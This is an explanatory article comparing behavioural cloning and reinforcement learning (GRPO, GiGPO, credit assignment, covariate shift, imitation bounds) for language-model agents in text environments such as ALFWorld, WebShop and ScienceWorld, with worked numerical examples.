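# Behavioural cloning and reward-guided exploration for language-model agents in text environments

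## What are the two training methods, and what does it mean to generalise?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, chooses actions to pursue a goal. A text environment describes a situation in words, the model writes a command, and the environment describes the result. Examples include household games, simulated web shops and the command line of a real computer.

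Developers train language-model agents in two main ways. In behavioural cloning (BC), the model learns to reproduce the actions an expert took in recorded attempts. In reward-guided exploration, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the model chooses its own actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely. People often say that RL generalises and imitation memorises, but how true this is depends on what they mean by "generalise", a word researchers have used for at least five different tests.

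### How a language model acts in a text environment

In each attempt, the model reads an instruction and a first observation, writes an action, reads the observation that comes back, and repeats this until the task ends or it reaches the step limit. The environment then returns a reward. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a collection of fourteen such environments, uses final rewards between 0 and 1. Its agents follow ReAct, a format in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action.

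Here is an invented attempt at the instruction "put a cold pear on the side table", without the reasoning.

| Step | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A kitchen with a fridge, a cupboard, a counter and a side table. | go to cupboard |
| 2 | The cupboard is closed. | open cupboard |
| 3 | The cupboard holds a plate and a pear. | take pear from cupboard |
| 4 | You are holding the pear. | cool pear with fridge |
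| 5 | Nothing happens. | go to fridge |
| 6 | The fridge is closed. | cool pear with fridge |
| 7 | The pear is cold. | go to side table |
| 8 | The side table is empty. | put pear on side table |

The last action completes the task and earns a reward of 1. The state at any step is the history so far, so at step 5 it consists of the instruction, the first four rows and the words "Nothing happens". The policy, here the language model, is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability in that state. The whole record is a trajectory, which is called a demonstration if an expert produced it for the agent to copy and a rollout if the policy under study produced it.

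The kitchen is also partially observable, which means that the text leaves out information that matters. Nothing before step 3 reveals where the pear is, and the opening description would be the same if the pear were in the fridge. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the uncertainty in two of the environments below, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, as limited to where objects are. That fits the household tasks but is too narrow for the full set of ScienceWorld tasks, some of which ask whether an unnamed substance conducts electricity. An agent cannot determine that by searching more places.

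Many agents see only the most recent part of the history. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) gave their model only the last three observations and the last two actions.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole action is the product over its tokens w₁ to wₙ:

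P(action | state) = P(w₁ | state) × P(w₂ | state, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | state, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Carta and colleagues used this product to score every command on a short fixed list, then rescaled the scores to sum to one and drew an action from the resulting distribution. Most other systems let the model write freely, so it can write commands that the environment cannot parse. It therefore matters a good deal whether an environment lists its valid actions, because without a list the agent has to compose its own commands.

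### Cloning and exploration

Suppose an expert produced the pear trajectory. Cloning turns it into eight training examples, and in each one the model learns to write what the expert wrote, given the history up to that row. The model takes no actions in the kitchen during training. Because the expert went to the cupboard at step 1, training makes "go to counter" less likely at that step, even if a second pear was lying on the counter. For a language model, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations.

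Now suppose the model produced the trajectory itself. There is no expert action to compare with at any row, and the only feedback is the reward of 1 at the end. The simplest form of training then raises the probability of all eight actions, including the useless attempt at step 4 to cool the pear from across the room. Finding out which actions made a difference requires comparing many rollouts.

Cloning goes back at least to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a van from camera images. Later versions learned from a person's steering while that person drove.

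Reinforcement learning also came to text games through small networks. A typical one, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) of 2016, encodes the observation and each candidate command separately and learns to pick the command with the highest expected reward. The DRRN used in *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) had 1.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a language model now considered small. Such a network needs a list of candidate commands to choose from. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to train a network to write commands token by token from reward alone, but it almost never produced a valid one, so they turned to imitation.

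Other researchers treated text games as a sequence problem, with the observation as input and the next action as output, and trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) by behavioural cloning on recorded games. Wang and Jansen (2023), in *Self-Supervised Behavior Cloned Transformers are Path Crawlers for Text Games*, point out that somebody has to supply the winning playthroughs. In the same year, Carta and colleagues used a pretrained language model, Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, as the policy and trained it by reinforcement learning inside the environment. A pretrained model has already learned that people open cupboards and pick up keys, so its early attempts are much less random than those of an untrained network.

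### The environments

In BabyAI-Text, which Carta and colleagues adapted from an older grid game, the agent moves around a small room and reads sentences that describe where objects are, such as a yellow box two steps to the left and one step forward. The prompt lists six commands, whether or not they are useful at that moment. An agent that succeeds after N of H allowed steps receives a reward of 1 − 0.9N/H, so one that uses half its steps receives 0.55, and one that fails receives 0. A scripted bot that always succeeds supplies the demonstrations. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different text version of BabyAI, with higher-level commands such as "go to" and a list of the currently available actions at every step, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

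ALFWorld is the household game that the pear example imitates. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A rule-based expert provides demonstrations by splitting each task into subgoals and carrying them out in order. The agent receives a reward only for completing the goal. The game engine can list valid commands, but Shridhar and colleagues dropped the list because their agents overfitted to it. Later prompts often give command templates instead. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prints ten of them, with blanks for the objects. The agent can see from a template how to phrase a "heat" command, but not whether there is anything to heat.

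ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of elementary-school experiment, from melting a substance to crossing plants, set in ten connected locations. Completing subgoals, such as turning on the stove, adds to a score that runs from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues produced demonstrations by writing a solver by hand for each kind of task. There are roughly 200,000 combinations of action and object at each step. Most are meaningless, but the simulator can list the valid ones. The cloned agent in the original study needed this list. Without it, the agent scored zero because its commands were so often invalid or useless.

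Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent types search queries and clicks buttons until it buys something. It gets no separate list of actions, but it can read the buttons on the page. People recorded over 1,600 demonstrations. The reward comes once, at purchase, and is the share of requirements that the product meets, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. If the instruction names two attributes, one colour and a price limit, the right type of shoe that meets every requirement except colour earns 3/4. "Graded" describes this reward better than "dense", the term in Xi and colleagues' 2026 paper, because the agent receives nothing before the end. The reward is also generous, so the average score can be much higher than the success rate. A fixed rule that searched for the whole instruction and bought the first result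 scored 45.6 out of 100 on average, but got only 9.6% of purchases fully right.

*ADaPT* (2023) introduced TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts Minecraft items using three commands: get, craft and inventory. The agent sees the recipes it needs mixed with up to ten irrelevant ones, and has to infer which raw materials it can obtain with "get". It receives a reward of 1 when the target item enters its inventory. *AgentGym* later added 374 demonstrations.

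Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets without trapping them against a wall. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a one-box version and score each attempt as a success or a failure. They describe the grid by coordinates because their model failed to improve when it was given the grid as a matrix of symbols. The moves are always the same four directions, so listing them reveals little about how to solve the puzzle. An ordinary search program can solve one-box puzzles, so it can generate demonstrations with little computation.

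Software tasks at a command line are the most open of these environments, because the agent can type any command the machine accepts and isn't given a list of valid ones. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported problems in open-source projects, while Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of terminal tasks. Reward usually depends on whether a set of tests passes at the end, and most demonstrations are recordings of stronger models' attempts that passed.

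### Where demonstrations come from

The source of the demonstrations affects what an agent can copy. A scripted solver is reliable but repetitive. The ScienceWorld solvers boil water on the stove and never over a campfire, although that would also earn the reward, so a cloned agent never reads about campfires unless it ends up at one by accident. Human shoppers vary more and make mistakes; Yao and colleagues recruited 13 workers and chose the best seven as experts.

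Stronger language models are now a common source of demonstrations for cloning. For *AgentGym*, Xi and colleagues collected trajectories from models such as GPT-4-Turbo and from crowd workers, and filtered them by reward or correctness. The larger of their two sets holds 14,485 trajectories, which average about five rounds in WebShop and twenty in ScienceWorld. Filtering slightly blurs the line between the two methods, because it selects the data using a reward signal, which cloning supposedly does without.

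A program can also search for demonstrations automatically. Wang and Jansen had a program try out action sequences in simple games and keep those that led to reward, but found that winning alone is a poor criterion for choosing demonstrations. In one game, the agent must read a multiplication problem and put the matching number of items in a box. The shortest winning sequence skips the reading and goes straight to the 24 bananas. An agent can't usefully learn from this sequence because it can't know the right number without reading the problem. Wang and Jansen therefore trained small models on each group of sequences and kept the groups whose models did well on new games.

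### Five kinds of test

The mildest test of generalisation keeps the environment and the type of task but changes the details. ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged and 134 in rooms not used in training. It calls the tasks in new rooms "unseen", though the commands, the six task types and the goal templates are the same as in training. The pairing of object and destination can also be new. For example, one agent had to put a watch in a safe, a combination it had never been given as a goal. ScienceWorld reserves some substances, animals and plants for testing.

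Other tests keep the task the same but change the words. Carta and colleagues replaced object names with nouns absent from training, then with invented ones such as "faze dax". They also replaced commands with synonyms ("move ahead" for "go forward") and translated the whole environment into French. Shridhar and colleagues replaced template instructions with human-written goals, which added 66 new verbs and 189 new nouns.

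One can also make the tasks harder. In TextCraft, a natural measure of difficulty is the depth of the recipe. A beehive, for example, needs planks and honeycomb, which need ingredients of their own. Xi and colleagues' 2026 study used a rougher measure that works in any environment. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, eight times on each task and used its average result to sort the tasks into easy and hard. The hard tasks are therefore hard for that model, but not necessarily longer or deeper.

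Generalising to an unseen environment, where observations, commands and goals all differ from those in training, is a much bigger jump. Liu and colleagues formally define in-domain tests as splitting the tasks of one environment into two non-overlapping sets, and cross-domain tests as splitting the environments themselves. They train in one of four environments and test in the other three.

Researchers measure retention by training an agent on one environment, then on a second, and testing it again on the first. Xi and colleagues did this in 2026 for all 20 ordered pairs of five environments. Training can also make a model forget abilities unrelated to agent tasks, so the cloning data in *AgentGym* include general text meant to preserve the model's ordinary language ability.

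An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another because each test changes something different that a policy may rely on. An agent that has learned to pick its command from a printed list can do well on new tasks, and perhaps on harder ones, while the list is available. Its reliance on the list shows only in an environment without one. Retention tests measure how much later training overwrites, not how the agent would handle an environment it has never seen.

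Even two tests of the same kind can give different results. The success rate of Carta and colleagues' agent fell by 13% when objects had invented names and by 87% when commands used synonyms. If they had tested only the invented names, they would have reported a robust agent. In French, on the simplest navigation task, the agent succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions.

Liu and colleagues observe that much of the published evidence for "RL generalization" comes from held-out tasks in a familiar domain. In their own preliminary runs, the same model's scores rose in the training environment and fell in other environments. Testing only in the training environment would have made the model look successful.

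These studies used small models, with 780 million parameters in Carta and colleagues' study, three and seven billion in Xi and colleagues' 2026 study, and eight billion in Liu and colleagues' study. The commercial agents of 2026 start from far broader training, and it is unclear how many of the findings would hold for them.

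## How does each training signal change the model?

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Training adjusts the model's weights, which changes the logits and therefore the probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to one, making one action more likely makes others less likely. Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning both work this way, but they differ in which actions they make more likely and by how much.

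### The cloning loss

The cloning loss for a single step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. For N recorded steps, each with a state sᵢ and an expert action aᵢ, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write the total as

L = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π is the policy. An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is a sum over tokens. Suppose the expert wrote "take pear from cupboard" and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The whole command then has probability 0.36, and its loss is 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11 + 0 = 1.02. Most of the loss comes from "pear", the word the model was least sure of. The kitchen's replies are input only, so they add nothing to the loss.

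If we treat each whole command as having one logit, a demonstration raises the logit of the expert's command by the step size times one minus its probability, and lowers the logit of every other command by the step size times its own probability. Cloning therefore changes the logits a lot when the model gave the expert's command a low probability, and barely changes them when the model would have written that command anyway. Over many demonstrations of the same state, the average change in a command's logit is proportional to the expert's frequency minus the model's probability, so it vanishes when the two match. If the expert opens the wrong cupboard one time in ten, the model learns to make the same mistake at that rate.

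### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise J, the expected reward. One can't calculate how a small change in the model's weights would alter the kitchen's replies, because the kitchen is a separate program. The policy gradient avoids this problem by using only the probabilities of actions the model actually took:

∇J = average of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The average is over states and actions from the model's own rollouts. ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights. The advantage A is the expected reward after taking action a in state s, minus the model's average reward from that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting this average reward, called the baseline, makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

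The term ∇ log π(a | s) also appears in cloning, because minimising −log π(a | s) is the same as maximising log π(a | s). Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) therefore write both methods as one update in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The update maximises the average of w(s, a) × log π(a | s) for some weight w. The remaining choices are which policy visits the states, which policy supplies the actions and what weight each action gets.

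| Method | Who visits the states | Who supplies the actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The expert | The expert | Always 1 |
| Policy gradient | The model | The model | The advantage, positive or negative |

Other methods combine elements of both. In DAgger, the learner visits some of the states, but a teacher supplies all the target actions. On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a comparison between the learner's probabilities and the teacher's.

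Filtering demonstrations also fits this scheme, because it gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. For their cloning baseline, Li and colleagues ran a teacher model on 2,338 software tasks and kept only the 684 attempts that passed the tests.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, includes an earlier version of this table and compares several ways of further training a 1.3-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. Late in training, copying correct answers from the current model worked much better than copying them from the initial model, although correct answers had the same weight in both cases. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely and varies how strongly it adjusts each answer's probability, did better still. Both the source of the data and the weights seem to matter, at least in mathematics, where an attempt is one uninterrupted piece of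 writing.

### A choice with two right answers

Suppose a task has a single decision, and the instruction is to find a pear. There is one on the counter and one in the fridge, while the cupboard is empty. The model is most likely to choose the cupboard, and the expert goes to the fridge.

| | Cupboard | Counter | Fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's probability at the start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
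| Change in logit from cloning | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Expected change in logit from the policy gradient | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Probability after one cloning step | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Probability after one policy-gradient step | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The cloning row follows from the rule above. The policy gradient uses a baseline of 0.4 because the model finds a pear 40% of the time. The expected change in each action's logit is probability × (reward − baseline), which for the counter is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. Both updates use a step size of one.

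Behavioural cloning makes the expert's choice more likely and going to the counter less likely, although both are equally good. The policy gradient reinforces both correct actions, but it reinforces going to the counter three times as strongly because the model already goes there three times as often.

A single attempt makes the reason clearer. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the update for one sampled action as the cloning update multiplied by the difference between the reward and the baseline. If the model goes to the fridge, this difference is 0.6, so the logits change by 0.6 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), or (−0.36, −0.18, +0.54), which is the same direction as cloning. But the model goes to the fridge in only one attempt in ten, and each of its more frequent trips to the counter slightly lowers the fridge's logit.

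Over many steps, the small initial preference grows. If training follows the expected gradient in small steps, the probability of going to the fridge rises to about 12% and then falls. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, it goes to the counter in about 95% of attempts and to the fridge in about 4%.

Two proofs and a small experiment illustrate this tendency. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that correct trajectories that start with higher probability are more likely to gain probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small softmax policy had three correct outputs, and GRPO concentrated probability on the one that was most likely at the start. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO eventually puts all probability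 on a single action if the steps are small enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

These results come from toy policies with a handful of separate options. In a real language model, an update in one state also changes behaviour in others, so the tendency could be weaker or stronger. *DeepSeekMath* reports a consistent result. After GRPO, the majority vote over several samples from a seven-billion-parameter model was correct more often, but the samples were no more likely to include at least one correct answer. Training had made the model's existing correct answers more frequent without visibly adding new ones.

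### How GRPO computes the advantage

The kitchen example assumes that the average reward is known, but in practice training has to estimate it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in an attempt. The critic is often about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

GRPO does without the critic. The model attempts the same task G times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

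Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54. In the version Liu and colleagues give for text agents, every action in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

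GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around one. A separate KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model, and this penalty affects how much the model forgets.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the GRPO update for a group of rollouts points from the average failure towards the average success, with a weight proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed, 0.433 when two out of eight succeed, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, uses the square of this weight. A group with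 one success in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, instead of 66%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore puts more weight on tasks the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which can help with hard tasks but can also make training less stable.

### When a group contains no success

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. For a task on which the model succeeds with probability p, Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a silent group as

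p^G + (1 − p)^G

Suppose only one action earns a reward and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. If the model samples actions in groups of eight, about 99.2% of the groups (0.999⁸) will contain no success. On average, the model needs 1,000 attempts, or 125 groups, to take the right action once. A single demonstration of that action would immediately raise its logit by 0.999.

Silent groups are common on less extreme tasks too. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight are silent. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups would be silent across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. The DAPO method discards silent groups and samples more, which keeps the training batches full of useful data. However, the discarded rollouts still use computation, and discarding them does not make success more likely.

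Developers often choose tasks where a group of rollouts is more likely to contain both successes and failures. For this reason, Li and colleagues used 293 software tasks of moderate difficulty for their GRPO runs, with eight rollouts per task. Their untrained four-billion-parameter model solved only 5% of a held-out sample from the full collection.

### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration provides a target for every token, but it shows the consequences of only one course of action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to book flights from successful bookings. It never learns how the website responds to an invalid date, because the expert never entered one.

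The same gap exists in the pear kitchen. Cloning lowers the probability of searching the cupboard and the counter, but uses no information about what is in them. However long training lasts, the model remains more likely to search the cupboard than the counter, because it started out that way. If the fridge were locked, the model would probably try the empty cupboard next. Reinforcement learning can teach it to prefer the counter, because some of its attempts there succeed.

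Cloning also gives useful and useless steps in a demonstration equal weight. If an expert had produced the eight-step pear attempt described earlier, cloning would give the failed command at step 4 the same weight of 1 as the command that finally worked. The loss has no term for what happens after a command, so the reply "Nothing happens" would not reduce the failed command's weight.

### Which step earned the reward?

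Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, called credit assignment. If the model itself produced the eight-step attempt, and it was one of two successes in a group of eight attempts, GRPO gives every command in it an advantage of +1.73. In a failed attempt from the same group, sensible commands such as opening the cupboard get −0.58, as does the mistake that caused the failure.

Averaging over rollouts can cancel the credit that the useless command receives. Suppose the command appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures. Its pushes are then +1.73 and 3 × (−0.58), which cancel. But if it appears in both successes and the same three failures, its total is +1.73, and the model learns to repeat it. Such accidents even out over many groups, but this requires many more rollouts.

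Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, cites a set-up on software tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. When the only reward comes at the end, one wrong command at turn 3 lowers the probability of dozens of correct ones after it.

The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to return the environment to the moment before it, try a different action, and run both versions to the end. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect, provided that the two versions otherwise follow the same rules. Doing this at every step would take an enormous number of extra rollouts, and a live website usually can't be restored to an earlier state.

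*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces an approximation that requires less computation. Agents that start from the same point often return to the same page or room, so the rollouts already contain different actions from identical states. The paper's method, GiGPO, groups these actions by state and compares the rewards that followed, with later rewards discounted, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

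GiGPO's WebShop example has two rollouts that reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. GiGPO ranks the click on the right product first, the click on the wrong product second and "next page" last. The right product ranks above the wrong one because the reward came sooner after that click.

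Discounting ranks the correct click above the wrong one, but it can still reinforce both. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, and the purchase comes one step after the correct click and three steps after the wrong one. Their returns are 0.95 and 0.86. With a third attempt that earns no reward, the average return is 0.60. The wrong click's return is above that average, so training makes the wrong click more likely.

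GiGPO also depends on recognising when two states are really the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands. A short summary of the state is identical on both visits, but the agent had already moved a target object before one of them, so the remaining work differed and comparing the actions from the two visits would be misleading. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) also looks for shared states across rollouts, but links them into a graph before assigning credit.

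*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) brings back the critic and trains it to predict the final outcome both before each response and before each token. The response-level prediction sets the response's overall advantage, and the token-level predictions shift credit among its tokens. The table shows the reported success rates for models with seven billion parameters.

| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
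|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One advantage per rollout | 77.6% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | Adds comparisons at repeated states | 90.2% | 75.2% | 40.2% |
| VETTA | Critic for responses and tokens | 95.5% | 76.0% | 52.2% |

Better credit assignment helps, but the best method depends on the environment. Comparisons at repeated states brought large gains in ALFWorld and WebShop and almost none in ScienceWorld. Most of VETTA's advantage over GRPO in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld seems to come from judging whole responses. Turn-PPO, an earlier method that does only this, reached 94.3% in ALFWorld and 50.7% in ScienceWorld. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chen and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO results for ALFWorld and WebShop from Feng and colleagues, and evaluated each method on ScienceWorld only once.

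### Choosing from a list or writing freely

All these updates also depend on what counts as an action. Carta and colleagues scored six fixed commands by the probabilities of their tokens, and considered two alternatives. The model could generate text, which a program would have to match to a command. Or it could have a new output layer with one number per command, which is fast but doesn't use what the model has already learned about the words.

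With scored commands, the update works almost exactly as in the pear example. The six commands share one softmax, so raising the probability of one lowers the probabilities of the other five. The agent can't write an invalid command, and it needs no extra program to interpret its output. It starts with the model's existing knowledge of language, although long commands tend to begin with lower scores because their probabilities are products of more factors.

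This method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every candidate command at every step, so Carta and colleagues divided the work among several copies of the model. The method is practical for six commands, but not for the roughly 200,000 in ScienceWorld, unless the simulator first narrows them down.

A model that writes freely has no such limit and can reason before it acts, which is why most recent agents work this way. But the training signal then has to cover much more text. Under GRPO, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage, so a correct command also reinforces any faulty reasoning that preceded it. (The environment's replies get no update, since the model did not write them.)

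When the agent writes commands as free text, the two methods also differ more in how they teach the format of commands. A demonstration shows the exact wording that the environment accepts, and cloning raises the probability of each word in it. A model that learns only from reward has to produce a valid command before it can receive any credit. Choosing from a fixed list of commands removes that obstacle, but the agent must still find the right order. If a task requires one exact sequence of five commands, and the agent picks each from a list of six at random, it succeeds on average once in 7,776 attempts, and about 99.9% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

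## Why do small errors grow in cloned agents, and what repairs this?

A cloned agent learns what to do in the situations its expert reached. Once it acts, its own actions determine which situations come next. Suppose the expert in the pear kitchen always goes straight to the fridge, and the agent goes to the counter by mistake. The agent now has a history that appears in no demonstration, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and a second mistake would take it further from its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between the expert's situations and the agent's covariate shift.

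A language-model agent's situation includes its own earlier words. In software tasks, a bad edit changes the code, and the reasoning behind it stays in the history the model reads at every later turn. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the resulting drift on ten software tasks. Their students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, cloned from the trajectories of an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times, converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and compared the students' histories with the expert's. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together.

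Cloned agents therefore drift, at least on these tasks, but the measurement doesn't show that drift causes their failures. They may instead fail because of causal confusion, in which the agent has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the penalty from cloning errors that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert reaches. In brief, the argument has three steps.

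1. Until its first error, the agent does exactly what the expert would do, so it is still in the expert's situations. The probability of at least one error is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step, which is Tε.
2. After an error, the worst that can happen is that every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is at most the probability of an error times the most it can cost, or Tε × T.

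This gives

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

With an error rate of 2% and 30 steps, the bound on the total penalty is 0.02 × 30² = 18, out of a possible 30. But if the agent has a 2% chance of an error at every step, about 55% of its runs (0.98³⁰) never leave the expert's path. The actual penalty depends on when the errors happen and whether the agent recovers.

| Chance of an error | After an error | Expected extra cost |
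|---|---|---|
| 2% at every step | The agent recovers at once | 0.6 |
| 2% at every step | The agent never recovers | 7.7 |
| 60% at step 1, none later | The agent never recovers | 18 |

The last row has the same average error rate as the others, because a 60% chance of error at one step in 30 averages 2% per step. This case reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can prove a tighter bound without further assumptions.

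Most text environments give a single reward of at most 1 at the end, so an attempt can lose at most 1. The same argument then gives a bound of Tε × 1 = 0.6. With an error rate of only 2%, the agent's success rate could still be up to 60 percentage points below the expert's.

The quadratic bound covers the case where the agent never recovers from an error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a smaller bound for tasks where recovery is possible. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. For example, if opening the wrong cupboard wastes two steps, u is 2 and the bound for the 30-step task is 1.2. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so u can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and the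 bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

However, the milder bound uses a different ε, the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches. A cloned agent that rarely errs on the expert's path may still err often just off it, even where recovery is easy, because its training data contained no examples of how to recover.

### Does cloning have to suffer in long tasks?

The quadratic bound led many researchers to prefer methods in which the agent acts during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning often performs better than the bound suggests. They analysed whole trajectories instead of single steps. Minimising the log loss, the cloning loss given earlier, fits the probability of complete trajectories.

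Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the total reward is at most R, and the learner picks from |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ,

reward of the expert − reward of the clone ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound on the clone's lost reward doesn't depend on the number of steps. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a maximum reward of 1, the clone loses at most 0.14 in reward, with 95% confidence, whether the task has 30 steps or 3,000.

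This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. Their bound starts with an error rate per step and multiplies it by T to cover the whole attempt. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt. If that chance stays fixed as tasks get longer, the error rate per step must be falling. They also prove that, under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies.

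Language-model agents meet some of the conditions but not all.

| Condition | Do language-model agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the log loss | Yes, this is ordinary SFT |
| The same weights choose the action at every step | Yes |
| The total reward does not grow with the length of the task | Yes, in most text environments |
| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | Some scripted solvers do, but people and sampled models don't |
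| The student is able to represent the expert's policy | Doubtful when a small model copies a large one |

Learning is slower when the expert varies its actions. The bound on the loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bound still doesn't depend on the number of steps if the total reward is limited. However, it does depend on |Π|, the number of policies the model could represent. For a model with billions of parameters, a simple count is so large that the bound is useless for a few thousand demonstrations. Pretraining presumably rules out most of those policies, but the formula doesn't account for this.

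Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training clones with the same architecture as their experts. The clone's loss did not grow with task length when a simulated figure walked, or an agent played the Atari game Beamrider, for between 50 and 500 steps. It did grow in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complex expert, which is harder to copy. Software tasks seem more like the bracket task, because a longer task usually requires new decisions and not just repeated ones.

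The most serious gap is the last condition in the table. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied students that cannot represent their expert, such as a weak model distilled from a powerful teacher. An agent that sees only the last few observations, like Carta and colleagues', has the same problem because it can't copy an expert that remembers every cupboard it has opened. In such cases, training with the log loss can pick a policy whose error is larger than the best available policy's by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no loss that adds up errors step by step avoids this, even in methods that consult the expert during training.

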